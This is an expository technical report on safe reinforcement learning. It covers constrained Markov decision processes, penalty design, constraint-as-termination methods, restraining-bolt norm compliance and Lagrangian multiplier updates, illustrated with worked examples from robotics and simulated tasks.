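# Learning from Constraint Violations: Limits as a Training Signal and Safe Reinforcement Learning

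## Learning from broken limits: the basic ideas

Machine learning fits a computer model to data or experience instead of having people program its behaviour. Training usually tries to lower a single measure of error or raise a single measure of success, with no level at which the model counts as good enough. In a smaller family of methods, people set a limit that a measured quantity may not exceed or must reach. The training procedure measures how far the model breaks this limit, and the model learns partly or entirely from the size of that violation. Most of this work belongs to safe reinforcement learning, where the limits concern things such as collisions, motor torque and drug doses, but some methods for ordinary prediction use the same idea.

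### A loss with and without a tolerance

A predictive model has adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss is a formula that scores the prediction error (the difference between what the model predicted and what people observed), with lower scores being better. The gradient of the loss is its slope, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average loss over all the training examples.

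If a model's only parameter is its prediction $p$ and the right answer is 10, then using half the squared error as the loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-10)^2$, gives a gradient of $p-10$. The gradient is 3 for a prediction of 13 and 1 for a prediction of 11. It shrinks in magnitude as the prediction improves, but reaches zero only when the prediction is exactly 10.

Now allow a tolerance of 2, so that anything from 8 to 12 will do. The violation is the part of the error that sticks out beyond the tolerance:

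$$v = \max(0,\ |p-10|-2)$$

When the loss is half the squared violation, a prediction of 13 has a violation of 1 and a gradient of 1. A prediction of 11 has no violation, so its gradient is 0 and a limit-driven learner that started there would not move. If each step subtracts half the gradient, the error-driven learner moves from 13 to 11.5, then 10.75, and on towards 10. The limit-driven learner moves from 13 to 12.5, then 12.25, and on towards 12, the edge of the permitted range.

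So the limit-driven learner has many acceptable resting places, and which one it reaches depends on where it began and how it moves. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, build a whole training method on this property. They ask for a model whose loss on every single training example is at most $\epsilon$, and they ask for nothing else:

$$\min_\theta\ 0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every example } i$$

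Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. The objective is the constant 0, so any two models that keep every loss within $\epsilon$ are equally good solutions. This also differs from averaging because it limits each loss separately. Losses of 0 and 4 on two examples have the same average as losses of 2 and 2, but with $\epsilon = 2$ only the second pair is acceptable.

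In a real model, losses don't stop as cleanly at their limits as in the one-parameter case, because all the training examples share the same parameters. Ramirez and colleagues note that bringing the loss on one difficult example within its limit may require pushing the loss on others well below their limits.

### Reward, policy and value function

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, the agent, which is the program that acts, is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent isn't told the correct action, so it has to learn by trying. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

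The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. The value function $V(s)$ is the same discounted total as expected from state $s$ onwards, so it is a forecast, and the agent has to learn it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the basic rule, temporal-difference learning:

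$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

After one step the agent knows the reward $r$ it received and the next state $s'$. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is therefore a slightly better informed forecast than the old $V(s)$, and the rule moves $V(s)$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. The bracketed term is a prediction error, which *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2014) describes informally as the gap between the predicted reward and the observed one.

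Many algorithms then adjust the policy by gradient steps, using the learned value function as a baseline. These steps make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. Reward-driven learning therefore already uses prediction errors.

All this is based on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. Limits give some reason to doubt this assumption.

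### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to add limits to reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The usual reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It studies controllers that have several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimise one while keeping the others within bounds. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) had already treated the discounted version of the problem.

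In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a CMDP has everything an ordinary Markov decision process has: states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a reward and a discount factor. To these it adds cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. A cost has the same form as a reward, a number attached to each step, and it has a discounted total of its own:

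$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,c_{i,0} + \gamma\, c_{i,1} + \gamma^2 c_{i,2} + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the cost that $C_i$ attaches to step $t$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

A policy that satisfies every limit is feasible. If no policy does, the problem is infeasible.

Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for parcels and incurs a cost of 1 each time it bumps into something, with a limit of 0.5 expected bumps per shift and no discounting. One policy earns 100 with 2 expected bumps, another earns 80 with 0.4, and a third earns 60 with 0.1. The solution to the CMDP is the second policy, which earns the most reward within the limit. The first exceeds the limit, so it would be ruled out however much it earned, and the third gets no credit for being more careful than the limit requires.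 The second policy still bumps into things occasionally, but this doesn't violate the constraint because the limit applies to the expected total, not to each bump.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a CMDP as a decision process with several reward functions, one to maximise and the rest to restrict the choice of policy. A signal is a cost because it is used as a restriction, not because the mathematics marks it as bad.

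Because of the limits, the best policy in a CMDP sometimes has to choose actions at random. If a fast action breaks the limit and a slow one stays well within it, a mixture of the two can meet the limit exactly and earn more reward than the slow action alone. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, with $M$ limits, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single limit, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

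### Totals, probabilities and single steps

A limit can apply to quantities other than the expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, most of which use one of three kinds of limit.

| The limit applies to | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the expected total | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le d$ | average wear on a machine per run |
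| the probability of an event | $\Pr_\pi[\text{any } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$ | a crash in at most 1 landing in 1,000 |
| every single step | $c_t \le d$ at every $t$, with probability 1 | motor torque never above its maximum |

The expected total is the most common choice, largely for convenience, since it has the same structure as the reward. But it can hide large differences between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left, which brings 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. If only the *expected* damage has to stay within 5, going left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal. Average damage is still 5, but a short calculation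 shows that damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches 20 or more in roughly one in forty, while one in six has none. Going left exactly five times would also meet the limit on the average and earn just as much, but that limit gives no reason to prefer it.

A limit on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode comes closer to what people often mean by safety than a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability is never larger than the expected number, so capping the expected number at 0.05 also caps the probability at 0.05. Capping the probability does not cap the expected number in the same way. If a policy gets stuck in an unsafe region for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred, and is otherwise safe, its probability of an unsafe step is 0.01 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. It meets a 0.05 limit on the probability but exceeds the same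 limit on the expected number by a factor of ten. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they extend their method to cover both for this reason.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure in the special case where the agent incurs a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. This works when failure can happen only once, as with a crash that ends the episode. Even then, discounting distorts the figure by giving less weight to late failures. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total.

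A limit on every step suits a quantity that does harm if it exceeds the limit even once. Kushwaha and colleagues give robot torque, drone altitude, power grid voltage and drug dose as examples. These limits are harder to satisfy because chance events no longer average out, and engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism that corrects an action before the agent carries it out. A limit on a total that must hold with certainty can also be written as a limit on each step. The agent tracks how much of its allowance remains, and no step may use more than that. In the damage example, the agent needs this count, such as "two units remaining", to determine when to turn right.

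Wachi and colleagues separate methods that guarantee safety only once training has converged from methods that also guarantee it during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires limits to hold almost surely (with probability 1) even while the agent is learning. Mestres and colleagues give a somewhat weaker guarantee. With high probability, the violation stays within a bound throughout training, and the size of that bound depends on how accurately the agent can estimate its own costs. The distinction between safety during and after training hardly matters for a simulated robot, but it may be the most important part of the problem statement for a real one.

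### Events, amounts and sums

A training method can use violations of a limit in three ways, and people do not always mean the same one when they say "learning from violations."

A violation can be recorded as a yes-or-no event. In the tolerance example, this gives the learner almost nothing to work with. Predictions of 13 and 12.9 both break the limit, so the slope is zero and no direction looks better than another. Reinforcement learning works better with yes-or-no events because it does not need the slope of the cost. The gradient formula that Mestres and colleagues use combines the outcome of each episode, which may be a yes or no, with the slope of the policy's action probabilities. Actions that tend to precede a violation then become less likely. But violations may be rare, in which case most episodes carry no information about them. Achiam and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each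 step in an unsafe state, and in most of their experiments they added a learned estimate of the probability of entering such a state within a fixed number of steps. With that addition, the cost starts to rise before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

A method can also measure how large a violation is. If the limit is 12, a prediction of 13 is over by 1 and a prediction of 30 is over by 18, so the method penalizes the second more. This requires a quantity measurable on a scale, like distance or temperature, and a decision about how steeply the penalty should grow. If the method adds up the excesses, ten steps that are each 1 over the limit count the same as one step that is 10 over. If it squares them first, the single large excess counts ten times as much as the ten small ones combined.

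Finally, violations can add up over time, both within an episode and across training. Within an episode, the costs of successive steps add up to the total that a CMDP compares with its limit. Across training, a method can track how often or how badly the model has broken a limit in earlier rounds and increase the penalty for breaking limits that stay broken, which is the idea behind multipliers. Either kind of sum raises the question of whether a cautious episode may offset a reckless one, and the answer affects what mathematicians can prove about such methods.

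### How far the contrast with prediction error goes

The contrast between learning from violations and learning from prediction error is only partial, and it does not hold in two places.

The first is prediction. A limit on a loss is a threshold on prediction error. In the tolerance example, the violation is the error minus 2, or zero if the error is below 2, and reducing the tolerance to zero gives the ordinary loss. Ramirez and colleagues similarly note that when a model is flexible enough to fit all the training data exactly, setting $\epsilon = 0$ in their method yields the same set of solutions as average-loss training.

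The second is reinforcement learning. An agent that has to keep its expected total cost within a limit needs a forecast of that cost, and Achiam and colleagues define one "in analogy to" the reward's value function, with cost in place of reward. An agent can learn it by the same temporal-difference rule:

$$V_C(s) \leftarrow V_C(s) + \eta\,\big[\,c + \gamma V_C(s') - V_C(s)\,\big]$$

Suppose the forecast for the present state is 2, the agent incurs a cost of 1, the forecast for the next state is 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The better informed forecast is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, so the prediction error is 1.7. With $\eta = 0.1$, the forecast for the present state rises from 2 to 2.17. This correction would be the same if the limit were 1 or 100, or if there were no limit. The limit is used only afterwards, when the training procedure responds to a forecast that exceeds it.

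Much of the rest of the training method also carries over. Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with gradient estimates in the style of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm designed for reward alone. But a limit changes the goal of training. An ordinary loss or reward ranks all models, so there is always something left to improve. A limit only separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. In a CMDP, the reward then ranks the acceptable models, while Ramirez and colleagues' method leaves them unranked.

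### Four views of what to do with a violation

Researchers who accept these ideas still disagree about how training should use violations. Some add a fixed penalty to the reward for each violation and leave the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Others keep each limit separate from the reward and give it its own weight, which grows while the limit is broken and shrinks while there is room to spare. A more radical approach is to replace the loss or reward with the limits, so that any model that meets them is acceptable. Still others argue that an agent should avoid violations even while it is learning, because in some settings a single violation is unacceptable.

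## The case for putting violations into the reward

The simplest response to a violation is to take points off for it. If the agent reaches a state that counts as a failure, such as a crash or a fall, the designer subtracts a penalty $p$ from the reward for that step:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - p\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,s \text{ is a failure}\,]$$

The agent still maximises a single number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will work. The algorithm doesn't have to forecast costs separately or adjust a second weight during training.

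If the penalty for a violation is too small, the agent still gets more reward by failing than by staying safe. If it is too large, the agent might become so cautious that it earns less reward than it safely could. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for one class of problems, some finite penalty is always large enough, and raising it further does not harm the optimal behaviour.

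### The viability kernel

The argument starts from the fact that an agent's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car moving at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall and has no room to steer, it can no longer avoid crashing.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. With $\mathcal{X}_F$ for the failure states, it is

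$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{x : \text{some policy starting from } x \text{ never enters } \mathcal{X}_F\}$$

Outside the kernel, every policy eventually fails, so a safe policy is one that never leaves it. The designer wants the safe policy that earns the most reward. This is a CMDP with a limit of zero on failures.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic (the state and the action fix the next state), that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts inside the kernel. It also assumes that once the agent leaves the kernel, every policy fails within a fixed number of steps $T_f$. Under these conditions, for every penalty above some threshold $p^\star$, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and earn as much of the original reward as any safe policy can.

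The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel as the penalty $p$ grows. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its value does not depend on $p$. Outside the kernel, every policy fails within $T_f$ steps and so loses at least $\gamma^{T_f}p$, while the reward it can collect before failing is bounded. Raising $p$ therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without bound. At some finite $p$, even the highest return an agent can get by leaving the kernel is below the lowest it can get by staying.

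A policy that stays in the kernel for a while and then leaves cannot be optimal. Another policy could act identically until the first one leaves and safely from then on, earning the same reward before that moment and more afterwards. The remaining policies never incur the penalty, so the best of them is the one that earns the most under the original reward. A larger penalty only lowers the value of states that the agent already avoids.

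When time runs in steps, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward available in any doomed state, so the first term bounds the reward the agent can collect before it fails. The second term compares the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, $R_{\text{out}}$, with the lowest reward for an action that leads into it, $R_{\text{in}}$. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The bracket is divided by $\gamma^{T_f}$ because the penalty may arrive up to $T_f$ steps late.

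The assumption about $T_f$ always holds for a deterministic system with finitely many states and actions, but it often fails for smooth equations of motion, because near the edge of the kernel a fall can take arbitrarily long. Massiani and colleagues reply that such equations are wrong on this point. For example, a standard model of walking implies that some robots that cannot avoid falling would need infinitely many steps to fall, which does not happen with real robots.

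### How delay sets the size of the penalty

Suppose an agent can take a safe route with a discounted total of 8, or a risky route with a discounted total of 10 that ends in failure. If failure comes after $n$ steps, the risky route is worth $10-\gamma^n p$, so the agent prefers the safe route only when

$$p > \frac{2}{\gamma^n}$$

The table gives this minimum for two discount factors, with the totals held at 8 and 10.

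| Steps before failure | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 388 | 3.3 |

The gain from taking the risk is 2 in every row, but the penalty's discounted value at the moment of choosing varies. A penalty of 15 is larger than anything either route earns, yet with $\gamma = 0.9$ and failure 20 steps away, the risky route is still worth about 8.2. The agent takes it because the safe route is worth only 8. A penalty of 1,000 would be more than enough to make the safe route the better choice, and the agent would still earn 8.

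The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, and fastest for a short-sighted agent, so a designer can penalise an earlier event instead. If the risky route passes a point of no return after one step, a penalty there needs to be only 2.2, even if the crash comes much later. More generally, Massiani and colleagues recommend that where one doomed state leads to another, the penalty should go on the first. But people rarely know exactly where the kernel ends.

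Making the agent more far-sighted also lowers the required penalty, but only up to a point. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses reward for every moment it spends driving to the far end, and gains reward while it falls off the edge. A longer horizon gives more weight to the penalty for hitting the floor, but also to the reward lost on the drive, so beyond some horizon the required penalty rises again.

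The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simple satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. They then gave it a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, a kind of hint designers add to speed up learning. The penalty then had to reach 111, because the satellite could pass through the right distance on its way to failure, so some states from which failure was unavoidable now earned reward. With a different reward, which discouraged high speed and use of the thruster, the penalty had to reach 136.

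Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The theorem also allows a penalty of a million, but it describes optimal policies, and training still has to find them. They warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Early in training most attempts fail, so an agent facing very large penalties may learn to do nothing. And if the penalty for failure is 1,000,000 while the values of two safe routes differ by 2, a small relative error in the value estimates hides the difference between the routes.

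Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The proof relies on the values of safe states staying the same while those of doomed states fall. In a network, all states share the same parameters, so a huge penalty on one side of the boundary can distort the estimates on the other. It is an open question whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. The theorem also applies only when the limit is zero. If a designer tolerates a small risk of failure, there may be no fixed penalty that singles out the right policy.

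### Taking away future reward

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by failing. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing the penalty's size by using a rule that takes away a share of the agent's future reward for each violation. The method builds on the common practice of ending an episode when a robot falls, so that the robot receives no later reward.

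The method writes each limit as a quantity $c_i$ that should stay at or below zero, for instance a joint's torque minus the maximum allowed. The violation is $c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i)$. At every step, the training procedure turns the violations into a probability $\delta$ of losing all reward from that step onwards:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the worst violation of that limit in recent batches of experience. Dividing each violation by it makes torques, speeds and forces comparable. It also keeps the signal from fading as the robot improves, because the scale shrinks and small violations then count for more. $p_i^{\max}$ caps the probability that any one limit can produce. The procedure takes the largest of these probabilities, so breaking five limits at once is no worse than breaking only the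 worst of them.

Suppose a joint's torque exceeds its limit by 0.5, the recent worst excess is 2, and the cap is 0.25. Then $\delta = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. If the reward from this step onwards is 100, the violation reduces it by 6.25 on average.

The procedure multiplies both the step's reward and the value of everything after it by $1-\delta$, so nothing has to be drawn at random. The simulated robot carries on, so it can learn how to recover. The rest is ordinary proximal policy optimisation, and the change takes a few lines of code.

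This scheme works only if the agent loses future reward when the episode ends. Rewards must not be negative, or the agent could benefit from ending the episode early. In the example of the two routes, an agent that has already collected its 10 when it fails would lose nothing by termination. Chane-Sane and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when any violation ends the episode, the learned policy will respect the limits if the smallest reward is high enough. A designer can arrange this by adding a constant to every reward. The scheme suits a walking robot that earns reward at every step.

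They tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on torques, speeds, foot forces, posture and so on. Collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces had a cap of 1. The other limits had a cap that rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot room to explore at first. When they set every cap to 1, or ended the reward at any violation, the robot earned no reward, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. With the softer caps, a simulated robot on flat ground learned to walk and exceeded its torque limit only 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a more elaborate penalty-based method.

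The policies for rough terrain, also trained in simulation, then ran on the real robot. It had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope, and climb a platform about as high as its body, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Most of its failures were on the sideways stairs, which it often did not try to climb.

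In a second version, Chane-Sane and colleagues turned the task into a limit by requiring the robot to keep close to the commanded speed. Success rose to 91%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time. They suspect that it had learned to risk violating other limits to meet this one. That seems plausible, since only the largest violation counts at any step, but they did not test it.

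CaT puts violations into the reward and leaves the algorithm unchanged, but its penalty varies with how much reward lies ahead and how severe recent violations have been.

### When one scale has to serve several phases

The moving scale can also go wrong. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú et al., 2026) used CaT to train a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. The spacecraft flies up to the debris, presses an arm against each of two opposite sides, and brings it to rest.

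While it grips the object, the spacecraft's body should move at no more than 0.01 metres per second. During the approach it has to move at about 0.1. If the 0.01 limit applies throughout, every approach exceeds it by about 0.09, and that becomes the scale. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the grip may be enough to lose the object, but against this scale it looks tiny. With a cap of 0.25, the probability of losing future reward is only

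$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03$$

The limit is thus weakest during contact, when it matters most. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split it into a loose limit of 0.08, which always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01, which applies only during contact. The tight limit has its own scale, which the approach phase does not affect, so the same drift now gives a $\delta$ of about 0.5 with the higher cap they chose for this limit.

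The limit on the object's spin caused a related problem. The spacecraft can't affect the spin before contact, but the violation is already huge. Because CaT uses the largest probability, this violation would remove much of the reward from the first step, so this limit, too, had to be applied only after contact.

The full design succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. Another version, trained with a single limit that switched from the loose value to the tight one on contact but kept one scale for both, succeeded in 23.8%. The spacecraft still reached and gripped the object every time, but it usually failed to bring everything to rest, as expected if the shared scale was the problem. This evidence comes from one simulated task, though the arithmetic applies wherever one phase breaks a limit by far more than another.

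### Punishing violations or rewarding compliance

A designer can put a rule into the reward by penalizing violations or by giving a bonus for compliance, but the two are not equivalent.

The original restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps robots obedient in *Star Wars*, used a bonus to encourage an agent to follow rules. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that learns its own task while a separate authority imposes rules on it. The authority writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the agent reaches the market before sunset". Software converts each rule into a small automaton that tracks the relevant history. The agent learns with the automaton's state added to its own, and gets extra reward when it satisfies the rule.

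Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found a flaw in this approach when they applied it to conditional rules. Under the rule "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood", an agent that is not at a tree complies automatically, so it collects the bonus at every step. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of these bonuses and got stuck in cycles.

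In one small worked example, no bonus is the right size. A merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for selling it at the market, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can obey the rule and sell only ore, or break the rule and sell wood as well. It can also stay in a dangerous area, where it collects bonuses until its injuries end the run with a fine of 50. The bonus per step must exceed 103.1 for obeying to beat cutting wood, but it must be below 60.0 for finishing the trip to beat staying in the dangerous area.

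Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme, so that the agent loses points when it breaks a rule and gets nothing for keeping it. This removes the conflict in the merchant's case. The penalty for cutting wood must still exceed 103.1, but it has no upper bound, because staying in the dangerous area now brings only a penalty. This matches the theorem about safe value functions, where any sufficiently large penalty works.

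Separate penalties can also express what an agent should do once it has broken a rule. In a larger version of the game, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if it was attacked there and did not give up its goods. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area on the map, where it gave up its goods, but it avoided the next. This worked only because the automaton was reset after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have faced the same punishment whether or not it entered the second area, so it would have had no reason to stay out.

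The sizes of these penalties came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the same three researchers treat each rule as a separate objective and calculate the penalties needed to enforce a strict priority order among the rules. They also prove that if a single policy is optimal for every rule at once, it minimises the discounted number of violations of each rule.

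Strict priorities cause problems in less predictable settings. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended the method to neural networks and the game Pac-Man, and had to train agents with different penalties to find suitable ones. They point out that when every course of action risks breaking the most important rule, an agent under a strict order may neglect its task and all the other rules to lower that risk slightly. A very large penalty has the same effect. Massiani and colleagues could show that larger penalties do no harm because their agent can always avoid failure with certainty, and they expect penalties to distort behaviour where random disturbances make that impossible.

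## The case for a separate, adapting weight on violations

A designer has to choose the size of a fixed penalty before training, but often knows only the limit it should enforce. For example, a factory may want a robot to use at most a quarter of its motors' torque on average, but not know how many points to deduct per unit of torque. Researchers who favour treating violations separately therefore start from the limit, and in their best-known method the training procedure finds the weight.

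### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

For a CMDP with a single limit, $J_C(\pi) \le d$, the Lagrangian combines the expected reward and the limit in one formula:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier, and the term in brackets is the signed violation, which is positive when the policy exceeds the limit and negative when it is below the limit.

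If $\lambda$ is held at some value, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, because the remaining term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. So at any one moment the multiplier works just like a fixed penalty on each unit of cost. The difference lies in how it gets its value. The original problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda)$$

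If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If it meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is $J(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$, so the policies that meet the limit are ranked by reward alone. Algorithms usually reverse this order, putting the minimum over $\lambda$ on the outside. Kushwaha and colleagues note that both orders give the same answer under certain conditions, such as when the problem is linear or convex.

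To adjust the multiplier by gradient steps, the algorithm needs the slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ for the current policy:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = -\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

This is the violation with its sign reversed. A step that lowers $L$ goes against the slope, so it adds the violation to the multiplier. With step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

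The cut-off at zero is there because a negative weight would pay the agent for incurring costs.

### A running sum of violations

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, and the multiplier starts at zero. For simplicity, we use the cost of a single episode in place of the expected cost.

| Episode | Cost | Signed violation | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
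| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.55 |

The violations add up to 55, and the multiplier is 0.01 times that, or 0.55. The agent meets the limit for the first time in episode 4, but each unit of cost still reduces its reward by 0.55, the same as after episode 2, when the cost was 45. If every later episode also had a cost of 20, the multiplier would take another eleven episodes to return to zero.

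This lasting pressure is useful because the agent probably came within the limit only in response to a heavier penalty on costs. If the weight vanished as soon as the limit was met, the old behaviour would become worthwhile again. But the pressure can also push costs well below the limit, sacrificing reward for no benefit. The weight then falls, costs rise again, and training may oscillate. Some researchers address this with PID control, a standard engineering technique.

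The cut-off keeps the agent from saving up credit for low-cost episodes. If the next three episodes had no costs, the multiplier would fall from 0.55 to 0.30, then 0.05, then 0, rather than to −0.20 as it would without the cut-off. A violation in the fourth episode would then raise the multiplier above zero immediately, however low the earlier costs had been. In general, a multiplier that starts at zero equals $\eta$ times the largest sum of violations over any unbroken run of episodes ending with the latest one, or zero if no such sum is positive.

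Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as a price. The delivery robot from the start of the report had one policy that earned 100 with 2 expected bumps per shift and another that earned 80 with 0.4, under a limit of 0.5. With a weight of $\lambda$ per bump, these policies are worth $100 - 2\lambda$ and $80 - 0.4\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 12.5$. Below 12.5, the fast policy is better but breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. Above 12.5, the careful policy is better and stays under the limit, so the multiplier falls. The multiplier therefore hovers around 12.5, which is the reward lost for each bump avoided (20 points for 1.6 bumps). If the robot uses the fast policy on one shift in sixteen and the careful policy on the rest, it meets the limit exactly and earns 81.25 per shift on average.

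### Saddle points and virtual queues

The method is much older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming* (1958), the economists Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa studied procedures that adjust the decision variables to raise a Lagrangian while adjusting the multipliers to lower it. The aim is a saddle point, where no change in the decision variables can raise the Lagrangian and no change in the multipliers can lower it. These methods are now called primal-dual, after the primal variables (here, the policy) and the dual variables (the multipliers).

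Michael Neely's work on communication networks, set out in *Stochastic Network Optimization with Application to Communication and Queueing Systems* (2010), uses the same recursion under another name. A real queue in a network grows when packets arrive, shrinks when the network sends them on, and can't fall below zero. To keep average power use within a limit, Neely adds a virtual queue, which is only a number in the controller's memory:

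$$Q_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ Q_k + c_k - d\big)$$

The queue grows by the power used in each round and shrinks by the permitted amount. Its length times $\eta$ equals the multiplier, as long as both are updated with the same measured costs. The controller then picks actions by weighing performance against cost, giving cost more weight when the queue is long.

The queue also gives a short proof about the average. Each round increases it by at least $c_k - d$, so if it starts at zero, then after $K$ rounds

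$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(c_k - d)\ \le\ \frac{Q_K}{K}$$

If the queue grows more slowly than the number of rounds, any average excess over the limit shrinks towards zero. Proofs that the queue stays short usually assume that some policy can keep costs strictly below the limit. The bound applies to the weak violation, the sum of signed deviations, in which rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. Costs that alternate between 0 and 50 therefore satisfy an average limit of 25, as does a constant cost of 25.

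### Reward constrained policy optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combined the multiplier with neural networks, building on earlier primal-dual work in reinforcement learning that included a 2005 algorithm by Vivek Borkar. The method has three parts that learn at different speeds. The value function learns fastest and predicts the total of $r - \lambda c$. The policy learns more slowly, using those predictions. The multiplier changes slowest, so it stays nearly constant while the other two learn.

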